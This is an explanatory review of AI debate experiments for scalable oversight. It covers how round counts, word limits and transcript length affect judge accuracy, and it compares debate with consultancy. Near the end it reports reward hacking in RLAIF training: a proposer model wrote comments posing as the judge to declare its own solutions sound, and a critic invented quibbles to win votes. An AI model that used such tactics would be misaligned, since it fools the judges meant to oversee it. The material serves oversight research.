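# Round counts, word limits and transcript length in AI debate experiments

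## How a debate experiment sets its length

In AI safety research, debate is a method for checking answers that the checker could not work out alone. Two debaters argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge reads their arguments and picks an answer. The debaters and the judge may be people or language models, but the judge usually knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem researchers call scalable oversight.

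In the usual experiment, the experimenter assigns the correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. The debater with the correct answer is called honest and the other dishonest, whatever either believes, and both try to win. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) state in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a dishonest debater becomes less likely to win each time the opponent exposes a false claim, and training a model to win debates would teach it to stop making such claims. If it isn't, the best strategy may be to confuse the judge or prolong the debate indefinitely.

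The designer of a debate experiment has to decide how many rounds the debaters get, how much each may write at a time, and whether the debate ends on a fixed schedule or when the judge decides to stop it.

### Turns, rounds and words

A turn is one speech by one debater, and a round is one turn by each. In a simultaneous round, neither debater sees the other's speech until both have finished. In a sequential round, the second speaker reads the first speaker's turn before replying.

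Speaking order determines how many rounds a debate needs to include a rebuttal, a turn that answers what the opponent has already said. A simultaneous debate of one round has no rebuttal, so the judge gets two separate essays. A second round lets each debater attack the other's opening, and a third lets each answer the attack. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) chose three rounds for this reason in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also wanted a version in which a human judge could comment twice, after the first and second rounds.

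In a sequential debate, the second speaker can rebut the first in the opening round, but also gets the last word. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran both sequential and simultaneous debates. Michael and colleagues combined the two formats, with simultaneous openings followed by alternating speeches. Their judge saw the speeches of a round only once both were in, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which debater was dishonest.

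The word limit is the most a debater may write in one turn, though some researchers count characters or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Transcript length is everything the debaters wrote, added up over all rounds. Its maximum is a simple product:

maximum transcript length = rounds × debaters × word limit

Khan and colleagues ran three rounds with two debaters and a limit of 150 words a turn, so a transcript could have at most 3 × 2 × 150 = 900 words. They asked the models for 100 words a turn and accepted 70 to 150, so a typical transcript had about 600 words and the shortest possible one had 420. These figures count only what the judge reads. The word limit did very little to limit computation, because each debater also reasoned in a private scratchpad before speaking, and in the main experiments the model wrote sixteen drafts of every turn, from which a second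 model picked the most persuasive. The six turns therefore took at least 96 drafts.

Some designs need an adjustment to the formula. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per turn, or 1,500 per round, but left the number of rounds open. Their judge could also write up to 750 characters between rounds. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model, the proposer, first writes a complete solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, declares whether it agrees, and then the two rounds of speeches begin. The judge reads the solution in addition to the speeches.

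### The hidden passage

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, QuALITY, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Crowdworkers read long texts and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about them. Other workers then tried the questions, some with only 45 seconds to look at the text and some with no time limit. Debate researchers favour questions that most of the timed readers got wrong and all of the untimed readers got right, because these have a clear answer that most readers miss when skimming. They then keep only two options, the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers marked as most tempting.

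In a hidden-passage debate, the debaters can read the text, but the judge sees only the quotes they choose to show, which software checks. Khan and colleagues used a tool that ignores punctuation and capital letters, looks for an exact match in the story, and labels each quote as verified or unverified. They told judges to trust only the verified quotes. Without some check like this, a dishonest debater could make up a plot in which the wrong answer was right.

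Judges start out knowing little that would help them answer, because the stories are mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s, which few people have read. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. When Khan and colleagues gave judges the question and the two answers with no debate, people were right 60% of the time and language models 48%, against 50% for a coin flip. Judges have to learn almost everything from the transcript, so changing its length has a fair chance of affecting their answers. Michael and colleagues also restricted their results to questions that take more than a sentence or two of the story to answer, since a single quote would settle the easier ones.

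Hiding the passage from the judge also creates a reason to limit length. The stories in Michael and colleagues' debates averaged 27,700 characters. Each debater could quote 250 characters per turn, so a round revealed at most 500, or 1.8% of the story, and 56 rounds could reveal all of it. The judge would then know what the debaters know, and the experiment would no longer test whether debate can make up for a gap in knowledge. To discourage long debates, the researchers deducted a little from the judge's score for each extra round.

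The judge's time limits a debate's length even when no text is hidden from the judge. Supervision by debate is of little use if judging takes as long as doing the work from scratch. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, set up debates with no hidden text about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. They told the debaters to stay within 100 words a turn so that human judges would keep paying attention. Word limits also matter for model judges, which have verbosity bias, a tendency to favour the longer argument whatever its quality. Khan and colleagues imposed their word limit partly to stop debaters from winning by writing more.

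### Consultancy

Researchers test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues alone. The experimenter assigns the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The judge does not know which, but can usually ask questions. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly.

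A fair comparison of debate with consultancy has to account for length, because two debaters can write twice as much as one consultant under the same limit. Debate might then come out ahead merely because the judge had more to read. Michael and colleagues therefore doubled the consultant's allowance to 1,500 characters per turn, of which 500 could be quotes. Khan and colleagues gave consultants 300 words per round, or 900 over three rounds, the same maximum as in debate. They added this control only in the sixth of their experiments with human judges, to check that longer transcripts did not explain debate's lead.

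Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used another way to give debate and consultancy the same number of speeches. In what they call double consultancy, the judge reads two speeches for each answer, as in their debates, but neither consultant sees the other's speeches. Both formats have four speeches and only the debate has rebuttals, so any difference in judge accuracy is evidence about the value of rebuttal.

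### Judge accuracy and honest-side win rate

Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, and the honest-side win rate is the share that the honest debater wins. The two are equal when the experimenter assigns one answer to each debater, because picking the correct answer then means picking the honest debater.

Researchers also use "win rate" to mean how often a particular model wins, whichever side it argues. Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues measured this by having pairs of models debate each question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. This win rate can differ greatly from the judge's accuracy. A model that debates a copy of itself wins exactly half the time, while the judge of those debates may be nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In consultancy, a judge who believes every consultant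 gives them a win rate of 100% but has an accuracy of 50%.

Kenton and colleagues tried a format called open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the opponent argues for the other. Suppose the protagonist is right on 80 questions out of 100 and the judge always sides with it. The protagonist's win rate is 100%, but judge accuracy and the honest debater's win rate are both 80%, since exactly one debater is honest in each debate.

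The design of Elasky and colleagues does not guarantee exactly one honest debater, because the critic is free to agree with the proposer. The judge labels the proposer's solution correct or incorrect, and both debaters can win or both can lose. If the critic endorses a correct solution, both debaters are honest. If it endorses a wrong one, neither is, and a judge who rejects the solution is right even though no honest side wins. Accuracy still has a clear meaning in that case, but honest-side win rate does not.

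Accuracy can be misleading here too. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the stronger models in these experiments, solved about 74% of the programming problems unaided, so a judge who approved all its solutions would be about 74% accurate without checking any. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1. F1 measures the judge's use of one label by combining how often the label is right when applied with the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The judge who approves everything gets about 0.85 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", or about 0.42 overall. A macro-F1 of 0.80 is therefore not equivalent to an accuracy of 80%.

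### Settings in the main experiments

The earliest experiments on QuALITY were very short. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the text wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer, and judges who had not read the full text chose between them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Later designs are longer or let the judge decide the length, and several have no passage hidden from the judge.

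| Experiment | Rounds | Limit per turn | Who ends the debate | What the judge can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 1 | Not listed | Fixed in advance | One argument for each answer; has not read the full text |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 2 | Not listed | Fixed in advance | Arguments and counter-arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | Open | 750 characters, at most 250 of them quotes | The judge | Speeches and checked quotes; story hidden |
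| Khan and colleagues | 3 | 150 words (target 100) | Fixed in advance | Speeches and checked quotes; story hidden |
| Kenton and colleagues | 3 by default | Not listed | Fixed in advance | Article hidden in three reading tasks; the debaters' full material in the other six |
| Arnesen and colleagues | 2 | Not listed | Fixed in advance | Speeches and quotes; story hidden |
| Elasky and colleagues | 2, after the proposer's solution | Fixed budget per speech | Fixed in advance | The whole problem, the solution and the speeches |
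| Carro and colleagues | 3 | 100 words | Fixed in advance | The two rival statements and the speeches; no hidden text |

The round counts are less comparable than they look, because a round doesn't always include a response. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters speak simultaneously for two rounds, so each can respond to the other only once. In Elasky and colleagues' design, the critic sees the proposer's solution before it speaks, so its opening speech already challenges that solution.

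## Whether extra rounds help the judge

By the end of the third round of a simultaneous debate, the judge has read openings, attacks and defences. Debaters can use a fourth or fifth round to present new evidence or answer a point from the previous round, but these rounds add no new kind of speech.

Extra rounds give the honest debater more chances to expose a false claim. They may also make a dishonest debater more careful, since it knows a reply is coming. But the dishonest debater gets the same number of extra turns and can use them to explain away problems its opponent has pointed out. However many rounds there are, nobody can answer the last one, so a debater can save a false claim for the end. Whether extra rounds make the judge more accurate therefore depends on which debater uses them better and whether the judge can still follow the longer transcript.

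The debaters in the experiments below were people or models not trained to win debates. Training could change the value of a rebuttal, because a model that keeps losing to a certain reply may learn to avoid the claim that prompts it.

### One and two turns with human judges

Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers for their single-turn study to read stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument could run to 500 characters, plus one to three quotes of up to 250 characters each. The researchers then recruited 194 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave them 90 seconds per question to look at the story and choose between two answers. Each question came in three versions: the story alone, the story with quotes, and the story with both quotes and arguments. Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with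 the quotes but no arguments.

Lack of time does not seem to explain why the arguments failed to help. Half of the workers given arguments answered within 57 seconds, and pilot runs with time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. Workers who said they had read the arguments did no better than those who said they had ignored them.

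Parrish and colleagues suspected that rebuttal was missing, because the writers had worked independently and neither argument pointed out the other's flaws. For the two-turn study, the researchers had freelance writers attack each existing argument, instructing them to respond to it rather than simply make a new case. The debate ended after these rebuttals, and nobody defended the original arguments.

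Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32, answered each question once after reading the opening arguments and again after reading the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes each time. As a control, judges answered other questions with the same kinds of quotes but no arguments. Judges could also abstain. The researchers first set the bonuses so that abstaining paid off for a judge less than 60% sure, and later raised the threshold to 75% because judges had been too confident.

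The table shows how often judges were right when they did not abstain, calculated from the shares of correct, incorrect and abstaining responses that Parrish and colleagues reported.

| What judges saw besides the story | Bonus threshold | After the openings | After the counter-arguments, or further quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes only | 60% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| Quotes and arguments | 60% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
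| Quotes only | 75% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Quotes and arguments | 75% | 82.0% | 82.9% |

Reading the counter-arguments changed judges' accuracy by less than one percentage point, and accuracy changed about as much for judges who saw only quotes. None of the differences was statistically significant. Under the 75% threshold, judges with arguments abstained on 26.1% of questions at first and on 22.0% after the counter-arguments. Judges without arguments also abstained less, going from 23.0% to 19.6%, so a second look or the additional quotes probably explain most of the drop.

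In a sample of counter-arguments, the researchers judged that 90% of those for the correct answer and 85% of those for the wrong answer clearly responded to the argument they attacked. On a ten-point quality scale, openings averaged 7.5 for the correct answer and 7.2 for the wrong one, while counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. The correct side's lead grew from 0.3 to 0.8 points, but the judges became no more accurate. However, the raters had read the whole story and may have seen strengths and weaknesses that a judge with five minutes would miss.

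Michael and colleagues later got a positive result on the same dataset. Their judges were right in 84% of debates between people, against 74% of consultancies. The researchers suggest three reasons why the earlier studies had not found a benefit. Their debates had no fixed end, so debaters always had to expect another reply and had more reason not to lie. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also never saw the story, whereas Parrish and colleagues' judges could skim it and might have learned more from that than from the debaters.

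The last explanation is even more plausible for the two-turn study than Michael and colleagues suggest. They say judges had 90 seconds with the story in both studies, but judges in the two-turn study had up to five minutes per answer, so they could have found some of the evidence without help.

We still can't tell from this contrast how much a third or fourth round helps, because the two studies also differed in length, the judge's role, what information was hidden and who debated. Most of the debaters in Michael and colleagues' study came from a university debate team. That study compared debate with consultancy, while Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with quotes alone. Quotes alone are harder for debate to beat, because quotes chosen by writers on both sides already include evidence for the correct answer, while a lone consultant may hide the decisive passage.

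Michael and colleagues have some evidence that one round is too few. In 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could refute the other's opening. To know whether early stopping caused those mistakes, we would also need to know how often judges stopped that early and were right. Judges may stop early on questions that look easy.

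### Up to six rounds with model judges

Khan and colleagues tested debates and consultancies of up to six rounds on 400 QuALITY questions, with GPT-4-Turbo writing the speeches and several language models judging. The model judges did best after one or two rounds of debate. GPT-4-Turbo stayed highly accurate in later rounds, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after the second round.

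These judges therefore gained at most a little from the attacks in the second round and nothing from the defences that followed. Accuracy did not justify the use of three rounds in Khan and colleagues' main experiments, and some judges would have scored higher with a shorter debate.

Khan and colleagues infer that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive to model judges as rounds continue, partly because of the honest debater's choice of quotes. They read the debates that human judges had got wrong and found poor quote choices by the honest debater in 67% of them. Often the honest debater left out a passage from the story that proved the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim. It also commonly repeated a quote from an earlier round instead of adding evidence.

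Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4 also repeated quotations when it debated: 35% of the text it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters. A round between two GPT-4 debaters added an average of 127 characters of new quotation, compared with 362 for a round between people. An extra round between the AI debaters of 2023 therefore mostly added more of their own words.

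More prose can make the judge less accurate. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues allowed debaters to use only quotes, only arguments, or both. Model judges were most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because the dishonest side could lie more easily without quotes. People in the single-turn study also did best with quotes alone. If an honest debater has shown its best quotes by the second round and then keeps repeating them, later rounds consist mainly of arguments, which help the dishonest debater most.

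Another measurement by Khan and colleagues seems to contradict the claim that dishonest debaters gain from extra rounds. A preference model picked the best of each turn's sixteen drafts by estimating how likely each was to win over the judge. When GPT-4-Turbo did the scoring, the estimated probability fell from round to round for the dishonest debater's drafts and rose for the honest debater's. Khan and colleagues conclude from this that the dishonest debater has a harder time convincing the GPT-4-Turbo judge as the debate goes on.

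Both findings can be true if they concern different judges. The preference scores came from GPT-4-Turbo, and accuracy held steady when that model was the judge but clearly fell with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Over the same six rounds, a dishonest debater might become less persuasive to a strong judge and more persuasive to a weak one. Scoring each round's drafts with GPT-3.5-Turbo as well would test this.

The scores could also improve without any verdict changing. Suppose a judge reads four debates and gives the dishonest debater a 40% chance of being right in three of them and 70% in the fourth. If more rounds lower the three 40% estimates to 20% and leave the fourth at 70%, the dishonest debater's average drops from 47.5% to 32.5%, but the judge still picks the correct answer in three of the four debates. More rounds may have made GPT-4-Turbo more confident in answers it already had.

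The judge and the preference model also read different text, which may matter. In a simultaneous round, a debater must choose among its drafts before seeing the opponent's speech for that round. The judge reads both speeches, so a draft that looks strong or weak alone may look different beside the opponent's.

So only the weaker judges' results support the idea that dishonest debaters become more persuasive with more rounds, and those judges' decline has another possible cause. Khan and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-Turbo as unable to deliberate effectively as rounds continue. Six rounds under their usual limit can produce 1,800 words, twice the maximum in their main experiments, and a weak judge may have lost track of a transcript that a stronger one could follow. Rounds and length increased together, so the result doesn't distinguish the effect of another rebuttal from the effect of more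 text.

Consultancy moved in the opposite direction and became more accurate with more rounds. Both honest and dishonest consultants lost persuasive power as the judge kept asking questions. That can still raise accuracy, because accuracy in consultancy is an average over the two kinds of consultant:

accuracy = ½ × (share of honest consultants believed + 1 − share of dishonest consultants believed)

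Suppose half of consultants are honest, and a judge at first believes 90% of the honest ones and 80% of the dishonest ones. Its accuracy is ½ × (0.90 + 0.20) = 55%. If further questions reduce those shares to 85% and 65%, accuracy rises to ½ × (0.85 + 0.35) = 60%, even though the judge now rejects more honest consultants. Khan and colleagues guess that questioning makes a model judge less inclined to agree with whoever is talking to it.

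The number of rounds affects how much better debate looks than consultancy. At three rounds, Khan and colleagues' model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate and 54% with consultancy. More rounds would probably have narrowed the gap, because accuracy improved with length under consultancy but not under debate.

Kenton and colleagues used a wider range of questions, taking 128 from each of nine tasks that covered reading, mathematics, coding, logic, science and images. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote the speeches, and the judges were the same model and three others, the weakest of which was Gemma 7B. They report that changing the number of turns seemed to have little effect, as did selecting the best of several drafts and asking the judge to reason step by step.

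This null result does not rule out small effects. With 128 questions and an accuracy around 70%, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a real change of several points could go undetected in a single task. Kenton and colleagues also found that, in the tasks with no hidden article, debate had at most a small advantage over letting the judge answer alone. They suspect that language models' usual training prepares them to answer questions directly but gives them little practice in judging debates. A judge that makes poor use of a three-round debate would probably also make poor use of a five-round one.

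All these model results come from systems of 2023 and early 2024. The debaters repeated themselves and missed decisive evidence, and the weaker judges struggled with transcripts of a few hundred words. Newer models may debate and judge better, so experiments on them could come out differently.

### Removing the rebuttals

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported tests on models released in 2025 and 2026 and also found no benefit from later speeches. They used proposer-critic debate, in which the critic can endorse the proposer's solution, so an objection indicates that the critic judged the solution to contain a mistake.

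To find out which speeches matter, the researchers compared four formats:

- In openings-only consultancy, the judge sees the proposer's solution and nothing else.
- In consultancy, the proposer also defends its solution over two rounds.
- In openings-only debate, the judge sees the solution and the critic's first response to it.
- In full debate, the proposer and critic go on to argue over two rounds.

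The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In each of five pairings, a stronger model debated and a weaker one judged. The table gives the improvements in macro-F1 on a 100-point scale.

| Debater, judge | Task | Full debate minus consultancy | Openings-only debate minus openings-only consultancy |
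|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. Measuring what the rebuttals contributed requires comparing full debate directly with openings-only debate, because the two columns of improvements have different baselines. In the three pairings where debate helped, the difference in macro-F1 between these two formats was too small to distinguish from chance, and the judge gave the same verdict in both on 94% to 99% of problems.

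That level of agreement is stronger evidence than the lack of a significant difference. The logic set has only 120 puzzles, so a significance test could miss an effect of several percentage points. But if verdicts match on at least 94% of the problems, accuracy can differ by at most six points, and it would differ that much only if the changed verdicts all went from wrong to right or all went from right to wrong.

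For the first Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues also replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model and tried a simpler prompt that dropped the original instructions to be sceptical and check step by step. The macro-F1 scores were as follows.

| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
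| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was 14 points with the smaller judge and the original prompt, about 7 with the simpler prompt, and 2 to 3 with the larger judge. The value of the rebuttals hardly changed across these set-ups, and full debate never scored above openings-only debate. A better judge gained less from the critic because it could find more of the errors itself.

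Judges get most of the benefit of a debate from the first critique, because it gives them something specific to check. On a programming problem, the critic might name an input that makes the program return the wrong output, and the judge can work through that input. On a grid puzzle, the critic might show that the proposed rule doesn't fit one of the examples. Once the judge has checked the objection, hearing the proposer deny it and the critic repeat it rarely changes the verdict.

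The critic's ability also limits what a judge can gain from rebuttals. In the three successful pairings, judges that saw the critic's response scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. They had already used nearly all the useful information in the critic's verdict. The critic could not change sides during the debate, so its later speeches could only support a position the judge already knew.

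In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critics were about as good as the judges at spotting wrong solutions, so the judges had little to learn from them. The judges also checked less once a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts and found that gpt-oss-20B had verified the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of them in the two consultancy formats and 16% to 31% in the two debate formats. It tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it, and extra rounds would give such a judge more to summarise.

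Two further results suggest that extra text does not in itself help the judge. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant, which independently solved the problem and defended its own solution. This added text and computation but no criticism. Macro-F1 did not change significantly for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one. They also examined programming problems where the Qwen judge first agreed with both debaters that a solution was correct, then changed its verdict to incorrect after the full debate. There the judge tended to make up its own counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and rely on it over both debaters.

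Five pairings are too few to establish when debate helps in general, and Elasky and colleagues measured only label accuracy, so they could not detect any benefit that rebuttals might have during training. Their judge could also see the whole problem, whereas in a hidden-passage debate, a later round may reveal a quote that the judge could not have found, if the debaters use their turns to show new text. Human debaters showed new text far more often than GPT-4 did.

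### Rounds in safety judging

Extra rounds helped, up to a point, in a study of whether AI responses are safe. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 11,100 responses to harmful requests, many of them disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. People rated how unsafe each response was. In the debate system, a critic points out possible safety violations, a defender offers more innocent interpretations, and a judge gives the final score. All three roles use the same model, so the judge is no less informed or able than the debaters.

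The researchers measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means a judge agrees with people no more often than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of cases and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75. The results below are by number of rounds, with Qwen3-14B in all three roles.

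| Rounds allowed | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |

The first round produced about three quarters of the total improvement, 0.125 out of 0.162. The second and third added 0.019 each. Each round in this system includes the critic's accusation and the defender's reply, so most of the gain came from the first exchange. Elasky and colleagues found something similar, except that they saw no gain from further speeches.

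Kappa then fell by 0.007 at four rounds and a further 0.004 at five. Lin and colleagues conclude that long debates introduce noise and let errors accumulate, but the drop is too small to support much of an explanation. If roughly three in ten responses are unsafe, the sampling error of a kappa measured on 11,100 cases is about 0.007. The results fit a plateau after three rounds about as well as they fit a decline.

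The number of rounds is also only a maximum, because a debate ends early when the critic and defender assign the same level of risk or when a speech largely repeats an earlier one. The costs suggest that many debates ended early, since the first round added $1.63 per 10,000 cases and the fourth only $0.23. The effect of a fourth round probably comes from a small group of cases in which the two sides still disagreed, and those may be the hardest to judge.

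Higher spending per case cannot alone explain the improvement. Lin and colleagues also ran an earlier multi-agent judging system, JailJudge, with the same underlying model. It cost $4.30 per 10,000 cases, slightly more than three rounds of their debate, and reached a kappa of 0.555. However, the systems differ in more than their debates. Lin and colleagues' system also screens out refusals, removes distracting text from the response and chooses five safety topics for each case before the debate begins.

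### Debates that end in a vote

Researchers also use "debate" for a method in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and take a majority vote. There is no judge, and no model has to defend a wrong answer. Varying the number of rounds in this setting can show whether more discussion improves the group's answer, but not whether another rebuttal would help a less informed judge. Du and colleagues (2023) used this method to improve mathematical reasoning and factual accuracy. Kenton and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2023), who cast doubt on such gains by finding that debate did no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote when both methods used the same number of responses. If three models each answer once and revise twice, they produce nine responses, so the fair comparison is a vote among nine independent answers. Without that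 control, an apparent benefit of extra rounds may come only from generating more answers.

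## Extra rounds when debaters are trained

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals almost never changed a judge's verdict, but their debaters had not been trained on those verdicts. In training, the verdict becomes a reward that shapes what the debater writes next time, so a rebuttal can be useful even if it changes no verdict.

An extra round can help training by increasing the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. Researchers usually reward a debater with the judge's confidence, or with its share of the votes when the judge votes several times. Suppose a judge votes eight times on each solution. After a critique, it gives a correct solution five votes and a wrong one two. After a rebuttal, it gives the correct solution seven votes and the wrong one still two. The majority verdicts are the same, but the difference in reward grows from 3/8 to 5/8, so training pushes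 harder towards correct solutions. If the rebuttal had won one extra vote for each solution, the difference would have stayed at 3/8 and the extra round would not have strengthened that push.

Training can also teach a debater to avoid claims that a rebuttal would defeat, as the NYU Alignment Research Group predicts. Suppose a false claim wins 80% of the votes if nobody exposes it and 30% if the opponent does, while an honest argument wins 60%. If the opponent exposes the claim with probability q, its expected reward is

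0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.8 − 0.5q

which is below 0.6 once q is above 0.4. Training should then steer the debater away from the claim, leaving the opponent little to refute. Deleting the rebuttals from those later debates would change few verdicts, even though the threat of rebuttal had caused the improvement.

This argument holds only if the opponent finds the false claim often enough and the judge believes the opponent when it does. If the judge believes invented objections as readily as real ones, training rewards debaters for inventing them, and an extra round gives each side another chance to do so.

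### One step of training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the most direct test so far, in which a model was trained on debates of different lengths. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model acting as judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means that the trained model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

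In their debates, a proposer solves a mathematics problem and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. One model plays both roles. A training step in the longest format goes as follows:

1. The proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The proposer reads the critique and writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge reads the problem and the whole exchange, and votes eight times on whether the proposer's original answer is correct.
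5. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remainder. Six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for bad formatting or excess length.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that turns with higher rewards become more likely.

The number of turns affects the reward for every turn before the last. In step 3, the proposer answers the critique before the judge scores it, so the critic may lose votes by inventing an error. Without step 3, the judge would vote before anyone could contest the critique.

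An extra turn also leaves less training for the others. For each problem, the algorithm picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it, continues the debate from each version to a verdict, and updates the model on that turn alone. About half of the training goes into writing solutions when there are two turns, and about a third when there are three. A rebuttal therefore has to make the reward more accurate to make up for the training spent on it.

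### Measuring whether the judge holds up

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and held back half of them for validation. The problems have known answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but not to reward the debaters. The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. On its own, the judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The debater started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

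They compared three formats, named after the order of the speakers. In A, the judge sees only the proposer's solution. AB adds the critique, and ABA adds the rebuttal. As a rough upper bound, they also trained a model with rewards based on the known answers.

Their main measure of the judge is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. Let TP be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, TN the wrong ones it rejects and FP the wrong ones it accepts. Then

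MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose the proposer writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct. If the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones, its MCC is 0.61. If the proposer later learns to be more persuasive without solving any more problems, the judge might accept 68 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. The proposer's acceptance rate then rises from 72% to 92%, while the judge's MCC falls to 0.29. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues define reward hacking as this kind of fall in the judge's MCC during training.

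### Results with the standard judge

In format A, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. In AB, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (A) | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
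| Judge reads the solution and a critique (AB) | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate raised peak accuracy by only about two percentage points, from 72.6% with format A to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% ceiling. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate is better, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They put more weight on accuracy not declining later in training with debate. On tasks without known answers, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

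The researchers read the transcripts and found that the proposer in format A learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, declaring its solution sound. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The researchers did not see this behaviour in format AB, although the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

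Early in training, the critic often confirmed correct solutions, as one prompt instructed. By the end it rarely conceded, because it earned reward only from votes against the proposer. It pointed out steps the proposer had actually skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems.

In preliminary runs with this judge, ABA did no better than AB. The researchers think this is because the critique alone kept the judge reliable, leaving little for a rebuttal to improve.

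### Results with a weakened judge

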